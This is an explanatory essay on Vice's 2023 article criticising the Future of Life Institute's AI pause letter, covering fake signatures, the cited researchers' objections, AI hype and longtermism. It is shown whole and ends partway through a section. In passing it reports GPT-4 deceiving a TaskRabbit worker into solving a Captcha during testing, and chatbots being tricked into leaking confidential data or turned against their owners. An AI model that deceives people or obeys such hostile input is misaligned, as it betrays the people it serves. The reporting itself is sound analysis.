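# Vice's "The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess" and its objections to the 2023 AI pause letter

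## The pause letter, the Vice article and the false signatures

Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* is a news article that Chloe Xiang wrote for Motherboard, the magazine's technology section, at the end of March 2023. It covers *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter listed more than a thousand signatories when it became public, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Xiang collected the objections that followed within days. Some of the signatures were fake, and a researcher whose work the institute had cited complained that it had been misused. Other critics argued that talk of distant catastrophe drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, or that the proposed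 pause was too vague to achieve anything.

### GPT-4 and the call for a pause

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Its maker, OpenAI, had opened the chatbot ChatGPT to the public in late November 2022. In the rush that followed, Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, Google declared a "code red", and both companies were soon using AI to improve their search engines. GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023. The trade publication Carrier Management (2023) reported that it could tell jokes and pass the bar exam, and *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) called it the most powerful AI system ever released. The pause letter appeared two weeks after GPT-4's release.

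The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the letter by complaining that laboratories were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, could reliably control. It then asked about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might one day replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation. FLI did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide such matters. To support its demand, it cited OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast their use of computing power grew. FLI responded, "We agree. That point is now."

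In its letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, while governments and developers worked on a list of regulatory measures. FLI did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, added that systems already on the market could stay in use, and that only a very small pool of developers could train anything the pause would cover.

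FLI was founded in 2014, and its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Its stated mission is to reduce "global catastrophic and existential risk" from powerful technologies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The most relevant example here is an AI that is far more capable than people and outside their control. FLI's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign.

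Musk's involvement drew suspicion from the start. He had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and become a loud critic of the company. His foundation also funds FLI, and gave it about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark called it "hilarious" that people saw the letter as an attempt to slow a competitor, and denied that Musk had any role in drafting it.

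### What Xiang reported, and from where

The surviving copy of the article has neither a byline nor a date. Xiang's name comes from Birchler (2023), *That "Let's Pause AI" Letter is a Mess*, a blog post of 3 April that links to the article's original address, so the article was out by then. Xiang wrote that the letter came out "on Tuesday", which was 28 March (the letter itself is dated 22 March), and she quoted from a press conference "on Wednesday", so she cannot have finished before the 29th. She did not mention the joint reply that the letter's first-cited authors issued on Friday 31 March, though it would have suited her purpose. The most likely date is therefore 29 or 30 March.

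Most of what she assembled was already public.

| Objection | Who made it | Where Xiang got it |
|---|---|---|
| Some signatures were fake | Xiang | No source given for the fakes; FLI described its checks to Motherboard |
| Signatories had doubts of their own | Gary Marcus, Emad Mostaque | A Reuters quotation; a tweet |
| FLI misused research and fed AI hype | Emily Bender | Tweets |
| The letter is misdirection and its remedy is vague and ineffective | Sasha Luccioni | A comment to Motherboard |
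| Hype makes present harms harder to tackle and will lead companies to lock their models down | Arvind Narayanan | A tweet, and shorter quotations with no stated source |
| FLI ignored the concerns about GPT-4 itself | Timnit Gebru | Tweets |
| The letter promotes longtermism | "Some", unnamed | No source given |
| The letter's defenders offered no concrete measure beyond the pause | Xiang | Her own comment on the press conference |

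The critics use "AI hype" to mean overstating what AI can do, whether to warn about it or to praise it. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, was the only critic who spoke to Motherboard. Building a news story from tweets is legitimate, and these came from people with standing in the field, but it limits what the article can settle. Apart from the statement on verification, Xiang printed no reply from FLI to any particular charge. She also quoted the letter's call for a six-month pause and its plan for safety protocols but left out the two sentences between them, which called for a verifiable pause by all key actors and a government moratorium if the labs could not manage one. Someone who read only the article would think the proposal was purely voluntary.

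Xiang also reported the case for the letter. Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the Canadian research institute Mila, told reporters that governments and other bodies needed the six months to understand, audit and verify the systems. He warned of a dangerous concentration of power and of tools that could destabilise democracy. Tegmark's worst case was that humans would gradually lose control of civilisation. The risk he already saw was losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies", a concern similar to one of Bender's. Xiang was unimpressed by both men and heard "hints of fear-mongering" in their remarks.

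Other writers soon cited the article. PC Gamer credited Vice with the news about the fake signatures. Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go Wrong* quoted the passages on Luccioni and Narayanan at length. Birchler, who had thought the letter "kinda dumb", recommended the article as a good breakdown of why.

Two other reports from the same week are easy to confuse with Xiang's. An AFP story of 30 March ran in the Mail & Guardian as *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023). A Reuters report of 31 March named four experts who objected after FLI had cited their work. Two of them, Margaret Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, do not appear in the Vice article. The quotations behind PC Gamer's headline, which had the letter "getting blasted by the very researchers it cites", came from Reuters' interviews and the joint reply of 31 March, not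 from Xiang.

### The false names

Xiang was right that some of the signatures were false. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates were both at the top of the list before the press embargo on the letter lifted. Altman's signature would have meant that he was calling on his own company to stop work. Perrigo noted that his name appeared briefly and then vanished, and an OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that he had not signed. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it heard. After the embargo ended, Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's name seems to have appeared at the top as well.

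Xiang's examples of false signatures were those of Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. Xi's was obviously false. LeCun's was more awkward because it was believable: he is one of the best-known researchers in the field, and his name would have looked natural beside Bengio's. He said on Twitter that he did not support the letter, as Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported.

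FLI says in its Future of Life Institute FAQs that someone shared the embargoed letter on social media too early, and that people then "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before FLI was ready to publish widely. This explains the first appearance of Altman and Gates well enough, but not Altman's return or Ja Rule's appearance, both of which Gorrell places after the embargo. An early leak can also fill a list with false names only if the names go online before anyone has checked them properly, which FLI did not mention.

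FLI quickly put up a notice that it was still collecting signatures but had stopped displaying new ones until its vetting caught up. By 29 March, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose director Tristan Harris had signed the letter, told reporters that every new name now needed human review before it appeared.

Xiang wrote in the Vice article that FLI had confirmed all signatories to be "independently verified through direct communication", but in the next paragraph she wrote that the letter had started out with false ones "despite this verification process". Timing explains part of the conflict, because FLI had cleaned up the list by the time she published. The rest probably arises because FLI had verified only some of the signatories. Aguirre stated in Carrier Management that FLI had verified "all of the top signatories" and that doing the same for the whole list "exceeds our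 capacity". In the notice above the list and in the FAQs, FLI also vouched only for the names near the top.

Xiang's sentence puts only the words about direct communication in quotation marks. The word "all" is hers, and it follows a paragraph about notable signatories. Most likely FLI was talking about those people, and her paraphrase broadened the assurance. Her "despite" is also a little misleading if human review of every new name began only after the fakes had appeared.

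There is evidence beyond FLI's word for the signatures that gave the letter its weight. Mila issued a statement that Bengio had signed, and he defended the letter in public. Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, confirmed his own signature. A Reuters reporter confirmed Musk's, and Marcus explained to Perrigo why he had added his. Most signatures further down the list have no such backing. The fakes are therefore a good reason to distrust the signature count, but they have no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea. They also damaged FLI's credibility in the week when it most needed it. Several people who work in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it".

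### How many people signed

The surviving copy of the Vice article begins with "More than 30,000 people", but other reports from that week gave much lower counts. Perrigo reported more than 1,000 names as the letter came out, Fortune (2023) more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters more than 1,800 on 31 March. The 30,000 figure fits a later date. The Guardian (2023) used it in September, and the counter on FLI's page has since reached 31,810.

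Xiang writes of Tuesday and Wednesday as days just past, but the total in the article matches coverage from months later. The copy has no correction or update note, and the mismatch remains unexplained without an archived version of the original. The Reuters figure is the better measure of the letter's visible support in its first week.

FLI's FAQs are also easy to misread. They list over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. Together that is some 3,300 people, well above the 1,800 Reuters reported for the day FLI first posted the page. The figures need not conflict, because FLI kept updating the page and was also collecting names it did not yet show. But the Reuters figure covers all signatories, not just chief executives, so the two 1,800s are unrelated. None of these totals is a count of people whose identity FLI had confirmed by direct contact.

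### Checks on later letters

FLI said in the FAQs that it had improved its process, and its current rules are stricter than its practice in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute (2016) explains them on the signatory page of an older letter on AI research. A "verified" signature there means that FLI has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration of having signed. Every other published signature still has to pass email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by FLI's data vetting team. Properly applied, those steps should have stopped the false "Xi Jinping" signature. The explanation is undated, so FLI may have written it after the trouble with the pause letter, or may already have had the rules and failed to follow them.

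The Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit, used email or personal contact to verify the signatories of its May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The clearest change came with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The statement drew many more names than the pause letter. The institute reported more than 15,000 on 22 October 2025, and its website now lists 134,015. In 2023 Aguirre had found some 1,100 names too many to verify in full. For the 2025 statement, the organisers ask signers to help evaluate other signers, so that the number of checkers grows with the list.

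## The cited researchers and the charge of AI hype

People cited in the letter's footnotes made a more serious complaint than the one about false names on the list of supporters. The Future of Life Institute opened the letter by claiming that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" could bring "profound risks to society and humanity", and that extensive research had shown this. A footnote to the claim lists 12 works, starting with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Xiang correctly introduced Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, as co-author of the first paper in the letter's notes, but the paper comes first only because the list is alphabetical.

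Some of the other cited works, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, concern machines that did not exist in 2023, while others deal with the language models of the time. FLI also cited Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, but neither book is independent support because Tegmark runs FLI and Russell advised on the letter.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Bender and her co-authors asked whether language models could be too big. Models were growing very fast at the time. BERT, a Google model they date to 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Switch-C, from 2021, had about 1.6 trillion.

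"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" puts environmental harm first. It cites an estimate that training a single model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. It adds that the people climate change hits first, such as residents of the Maldives, are also among the least likely to get a large model in their own language.

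Their next worry was the training data, which developers scraped from the web. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filters could narrow the range of writers further. One large dataset's filter removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and so removed material that LGBTQ people had written for one another. Models trained on such text pick up its prejudices. BERT, for example, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Developers who collect more text than they can document will struggle to find the cause of such a bias, so Bender and colleagues proposed that they collect only what they could afford to document.

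The title comes from the paper's best-known passage, which describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability and "without any reference to meaning". People are used to fluent language coming from a mind, so they perceive one behind the model's text too. The authors thought this made the models dangerous, because extremists could fill message boards with invented sympathisers and readers could trust a fluent but wrong translation. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

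None of these dangers depends on a machine being intelligent. Several arise because people credit it with an understanding the authors say it lacks. FLI's footnote to its claim about "human-competitive intelligence" cites a paper in which four researchers warn against that sort of description.

### The authors object

Bender went through the letter in a Twitter thread, which Fortune reported on 29 March. She rejected the phrase "digital minds" and the evidence for FLI's statement that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". That evidence was a paper by Microsoft researchers, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, and OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4. She called some of the letter's claims "unhinged", but she accepted part of its policy list. She wanted watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm, provided that people and companies were held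 liable. FLI had asked for liability for "AI-caused harm", a phrase that leaves out whoever decided to deploy the system.

Vice's statement that the letter "misuses her research" is Xiang's paraphrase of Bender. In the tweets Xiang quoted, Bender wrote that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural ecosystem. She objected that FLI had cited her for a claim she did not make. "Misuses" is a fair word for that, though it is harsher than anything in the quotations.

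Gebru went further, complaining on 30 March that FLI cited the paper but "basically say the opposite of what we say", according to eNCA's copy of the AFP story, *Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics*. Xiang quoted Gebru only on the harms of GPT-4 and the treatment of workers, so Bender is the only person in the Vice article who objects to the citation.

On 31 March, Bender and Gebru issued a joint statement with their co-authors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of FLI's recommendations but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said they had proposed watermarking in 2021, which slightly overstates what they did, since their paper only raises it as a question near the end.

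In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, the researchers also explained why they thought inflated language did harm. They said it lures people into trusting the output of systems like ChatGPT and misplaces responsibility. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, quoted their view that the race was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". The researchers asked for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products put out.

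Reuters reported on two new critics the same day. Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, told Reuters that FLI had treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" to promote priorities that suited its supporters. She also asked what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. The other critic was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had co-written a different work in the footnote.

Her case is more interesting than Bender's because she writes about existential risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the philosopher Toby Ord's distinction between existential risks and existential risk factors. A risk factor makes some other catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it could not ruin humanity's future by itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could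 push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons.

"Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor" proposes that existing AI acts as a risk factor through its effects on power and information. Governments that believe they are in an AI race may skip safety precautions and stop cooperating on other dangers. Technology companies have grown rich enough to resist regulation. In 2021, for example, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a proposal to make platforms pay for news. Facial recognition and similar tools give states more power over their citizens. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and describes plausible causal routes, but it does not estimate how much risk each one adds. It also states that the hypothesis does not depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in all areas.

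Dori-Hacohen made the same point to Reuters: "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks." According to Fox Business, she agreed with parts of the letter but objected to the use of her research. She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda, given the reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose paper was cited in the same footnote, stood by the letter. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. The critics Reuters named came from only two of the 12 cited works, so PC Gamer's headline about the cited researchers suggests wider opposition than anyone had documented.

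### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark responded to the complaints by telling Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He said it did not mean that they endorsed the letter, or that FLI endorsed everything they thought.

This is reasonable as a general rule about footnotes, because citing a paper does not imply that its authors agree with the rest of the argument. But FLI does not meet this standard if the authors do not endorse the sentence that cites them.

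On a strict reading, the cited papers do not support the sentence, which is about AI systems with human-competitive intelligence. Bender and colleagues studied language models and wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when these models do well on tests of understanding. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen set out to show what weaker AI could do. They allowed that some of the risks from human-level AI "are valid and deserve attention", so Dori-Hacohen might accept the sentence as an opinion, but her research does not show it to be true. FLI could have avoided the quarrel by writing that AI poses profound risks even without human-level intelligence and citing both papers in support.

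FLI's citation is easier to defend on a looser reading, in which the letter's opening sentence refers to GPT-4 and its rivals. Research on the harms of large language models is then relevant, whether or not those models are intelligent. In its next paragraph FLI described existing systems as already becoming human-competitive, and the first danger it raised there was machines flooding "our information channels with propaganda and untruth". "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had warned in 2021 about synthetic text and the rush to build ever larger models. It concluded that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", and ChatGPT is surely one of those. On this reading the paper supports what FLI wrote about risk, but still not what it wrote about intelligence.

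Gebru's "opposite" is therefore right about capability and wrong about risk. The strict reading is still the better one. FLI wanted to stop the training of *more powerful* models because it thought power was the danger, which Bender denied. FLI was using the authority of a well-known paper to support the one point on which its authors would most obviously disagree. A PDF of the letter that FLI made on 5 May 2023 has the same sentence and still lists both papers in the footnote.

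### Whether the letter was hype

The letter could be right about AI even if its citation was unfair. Bender and her colleagues had a reasonable objection to how FLI used their 2021 paper, and later events don't affect that objection. But the charge of hype depends partly on how capable AI systems were and would become.

Like Bender's side, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the charge of AI hype. They argued in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that FLI depicted language models as much more powerful than they were. They thought this helped the companies by "portraying them as creators of otherworldly tools".

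In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that current systems were "human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", that many leading scientists thought AGI was achievable, and that no law of nature ruled it out. FLI admitted that it might be wrong, but said the consequences would be large if it was right. To people who still thought AGI was hype, it replied that AI was becoming more powerful whatever one called it, that nobody knew the upper limit, and that bad actors could already misuse it.

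The first answer contains no evidence, and the letter's evidence was thin. OpenAI was selling GPT-4, and Microsoft, whose researchers wrote the *Sparks* paper, had a large stake in OpenAI's success. GPT-4 was still new, and OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, so outsiders could not easily tell whether that data included the test questions.

FLI supported its second answer with examples, but they are about harm more than general ability. In one, researchers had used a drug-discovery model to design biochemical weapons, which is alarming but has little to do with chatbots. In another, GPT-4, prompted by testers, tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha for it. The last was a man's suicide after conversations with what FLI called "a GPT clone". That case fits Bender's theory better than FLI's, because a chatbot does not need to be intelligent to do such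 harm if the person talking to it believes that somebody is there.

Later measurements suggest that "human-competitive at general tasks" was an exaggeration in March 2023. Two years later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that GPT-4 failed half the time on software and reasoning tasks that take a skilled person about five minutes. A system like that can compete with people at many short tasks but at very few jobs.

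The letter has done much better as a forecast. By METR's measure, the best public model of March 2025 had reached about 50 minutes. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both results now look modest. As of December 2026, the leading systems produce new mathematics as well as answers to set problems, and they carry out long programming jobs with little help. Calling them human-competitive in those fields is no longer hype. FLI wrote in its FAQs that AGI might come "sooner than many expected", and people who dismissed that as a sales pitch were more wrong than FLI was.

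This damages the Stochastic Parrots paper less than it might seem to. The paper did not predict that language models would stop improving. It predicted that they would keep growing as long as growth brought better scores, and its claim that they lack understanding was not about scores. But it also says that such models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". Either such tasks include far more intellectual work than people expected in 2021, including research mathematics, or the claim is false of today's systems. Developers now also train models on images and on whether their answers are correct, so the paper's premise that a model learns from form alone is out of date.

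The complaint about responsibility holds up better because it does not depend on what the systems can do. "Digital minds" is still a loaded phrase, and a company that deploys a very capable system is at least as responsible for the results as one that deploys a less capable one.

### Bender's position in 2026

Bender has not softened her criticism. DAIR reissued the 2023 statement when another public warning about AI came out later that spring, and DAIR engineer Dylan Baker called the new warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. In 2025 Bender published *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Shortly before the book came out, she debated Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of the *Sparks* paper, who had by then moved from Microsoft to OpenAI. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes their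 debate on whether chatbots really understand.

*Media*, Bender's own list of articles and interviews, records a steady run of both through 2026, including a January essay on how people talk about AI and a June interview about the meaning of "stochastic parrots". In late April the BBC asked her about AI companies that advertise how dangerous their products are. "It's just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power," she said, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In March 2023 that would have been a fair comment on the two documents FLI relied on for GPT-4's abilities. It is still a good reason to ask a company for evidence, but the companies now have plenty of it in mathematics and programming.

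## Longtermism and the claim that distant risks distract from present harms

FLI's critics objected to the institute's philosophy as well as its citations. Xiang called FLI "host to some of the biggest proponents of longtermism". She described longtermism as "a kind of secular religion" that appeals to the Silicon Valley elite because it "preaches seeking massive wealth" to spend on the problems of the far future. She cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as an adherent.

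### What longtermists believe

Longtermists describe the view differently. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed what the word should mean in an early post, *'Longtermism'* (2019), and later added the definition he settled on: "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism is the view that this is "the key moral priority".

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define strong longtermism more exactly in *The case for strong longtermism*. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They take the far future to start about 100 years from now.

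Greaves and MacAskill base their case largely on arithmetic. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life. They compare this with the number of people who might still be born. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, at ten billion lives a century, that number is 100 trillion. On those figures, $100 spent on preventing extinction would match the bednets if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in four quadrillion. They admit that their argument may depend on a controversial way of treating such tiny probabilities.

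The pursuit of wealth that Xiang described is not part of longtermism. It is closer to "earning to give", an idea from effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. People who earn to give take well-paid jobs so that they can donate more. They can give all of that money to buy bednets for people alive today, while a longtermist can work for a modest salary on preventing pandemics. Bankman-Fried both earned to give and funded longtermist causes, which probably added to the confusion between the two ideas.

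Xiang's description is more accurate as an account of who funds longtermists. Crary (2023), a philosopher who opposes longtermism, lists large gifts to organisations linked to MacAskill, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advises. Journalists have accused longtermists of indulging their donors' techno-utopian fantasies while ignoring where the donors' wealth came from. Crary thinks this criticism is "correct as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete", since a doctrine can be right or wrong whoever funds it.

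In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, argued that longtermists had helped to start the race they now wanted to stop. According to Torres, they had promoted AGI as "this messianic thing that's going to save humanity", billionaires had believed them, and companies had begun building what they took to be its precursors. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and then signed the letter, fits this history better than the many academics who signed. Torres's argument is also about blame, and people who helped to start a race may still be right that it should stop.

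Popular Science also mentioned critics' claim that longtermism has roots in the eugenics movement. Whether or not that is true, FLI listed eugenics in the letter's last footnote among the potentially catastrophic technologies that society had paused.

### FLI's links to the view

Xiang's main evidence about FLI itself was that Musk, who "has expressed longtermist beliefs", gave it $10 million in 2015. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, announced the gift on FLI's website as funding for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial. Most of the money was for technical AI research, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge existential-risk research centre that Musk advised.

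Some of the money did reach prominent longtermists. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million grant from FLI to CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* appears in the letter's footnotes, directed the Oxford institute.

But Musk was not FLI's largest donor by 2023. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. That is more than 60 times Musk's 2015 gift. Reuters corrected its 31 March story to call the Musk Foundation a "major" donor to FLI instead of the primary one.

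The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently asked questions* says that FLI is not a longtermist or effective altruist organisation, and that Buterin's gift was unconditional and guarantees its independence. Still, FLI exists partly to reduce existential risk, and Greaves and MacAskill's main examples of how to improve the far future rely on existential risk. Xiang had good reason to place FLI close to longtermism, though Musk's donation was weak evidence of that connection.

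### Whether the letter depends on longtermism

Longtermism may explain why FLI wrote the pause letter without being a premise of the letter's argument. FLI did not mention longtermism, distant generations or space settlement in the letter. Its most longtermist-sounding sentence, about "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", comes from the Asilomar AI Principles, an older set of guidelines.

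Most of the letter concerns ordinary political issues that would affect people alive now, such as propaganda, lost jobs and the power of unelected technology executives. FLI's proposed remedies, including audits, watermarks, liability and a regulator for AI, would also affect people alive now, so someone could support all of these remedies without caring about people in the distant future.

FLI's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control are harder to classify, because the classification depends on how likely the danger is. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Five per cent of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting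 future generations. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths, and only the vast numbers of future people in Greaves and MacAskill's argument could make the danger a top priority.

The 5% figure is only expert opinion. But FLI and its critics disagree mainly about whether such a danger is real and near, and that question has to be argued on the evidence about AI, not on FLI's ties to longtermists.

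Many people signed the letter for reasons other than longtermism. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories in spring 2023, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" described in parts of the letter. They worried about misinformation, job losses, concentrated power and people growing attached to chatbots. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told them he had signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

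Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, acknowledged that their sample was very small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not reply, and the respondents cannot represent all the signatories. But their answers are enough to show that people could sign the letter without being longtermists.

### Three versions of the distraction claim

Xiang's sources made the more practical objection that, whatever FLI's motives, talk of distant catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. They did not all mean the same thing by this.

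Sasha Luccioni told Vice that the letter directed everyone towards the "hypothetical powers and harms" of language models when they could have been working on the harms "here and now". She wanted companies to disclose more about their training data and their models' capabilities, and she wanted laws on where and when people could use the models.

Timnit Gebru found it ironic that FLI wanted to pause anything stronger than GPT-4 while ignoring the problems with GPT-4, including "massive data theft" and the trauma of badly paid African workers. Torres made the same point about the Kenyan contractors who had reviewed graphic content for ChatGPT. The letter's text supports their criticism. FLI did not mention bias, copyright or the people who label data, and described economic and political disruption as something AI "will cause". It did ask developers to make "today's powerful, state-of-the-art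 systems" safer and more accurate, but it did not name anyone those systems had already hurt.

Arvind Narayanan made the most serious charge, tweeting that fears about the long term had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". This is a claim about intent, but in the tweet Xiang quoted, he did not say who had used the fears this way.

The claim was also useful to people who wanted less regulation. In *Time to push back on AI pessimism*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote that stoking speculative fears "distracts us from the real and present risks", and thanked Bender and Narayanan for their analyses. He also worried that stoking them could slow beneficial progress in AI, which was not much of a concern for Gebru.

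### The risks that Narayanan and Kapoor paired

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the distraction claim most fully in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main areas of AI risk. But they argued that in each area FLI had picked a speculative version of the problem and ignored one that was already hurting people.

| Subject | The speculative harm | The present harm |
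|---|---|---|
| Information | Malicious actors flood the internet with disinformation | People trust fluent text that is wrong |
| Work | Language models make all jobs obsolete | Companies exploit workers and artists and gain power over them |
| Safety | Nonhuman minds escape human control | Attackers exploit security flaws in chatbots and assistants |

They argued that disinformation is easy to write but hard to distribute. Capable open models had been available for some time, with no prominent case of their use for disinformation. As an example of present harm, they pointed to the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. When Narayanan shared the piece on Mastodon as randomwalker, one reader replied that the figure meant little without the error rate of human finance writers. The reader was right, but the example still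 shows that a publisher can trust such a tool too much.

Of the distant and present harms that Narayanan and Kapoor paired, those concerning work are the easiest to check now. They expected AI's real effect on work to be "subtler" than mass unemployment. They mentioned artists whose work companies had used without paying them, and workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT.

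Labour studies from 2026 mostly support the view that AI's effect on jobs is "subtler". Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

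FLI's question about automating "all the jobs" does not describe the labour market of 2026. But if young people are already losing opportunities to AI, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to treat job losses as speculative and only the effects on pay and power as a present harm. The forecast that AI will displace vast stretches of the workforce is also no longer a fringe one, since more than 200 researchers and economists, 15 of them Nobel laureates, have signed a joint warning about it, covered in *We Must Act Now*.

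On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor replaced FLI's concern with a different one. Users had already tricked almost every chatbot into leaking confidential details, and hackers might turn an AI assistant against its owner or use language models to spread worms across the internet. These dangers required no leap in capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right to call them urgent. But fixing them would not show whether people could control a much more capable system, which is what FLI had asked.

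### What Narayanan called "nonsense"

Vice gives a harsher impression of Narayanan's view than his own words do. Xiang quoted three of FLI's questions, on automating all jobs, developing nonhuman minds and losing control of civilisation, and wrote that Narayanan had called them "nonsense" and "ridiculous". But in the next paragraph she quoted his tweet that "these are valid long-term concerns".

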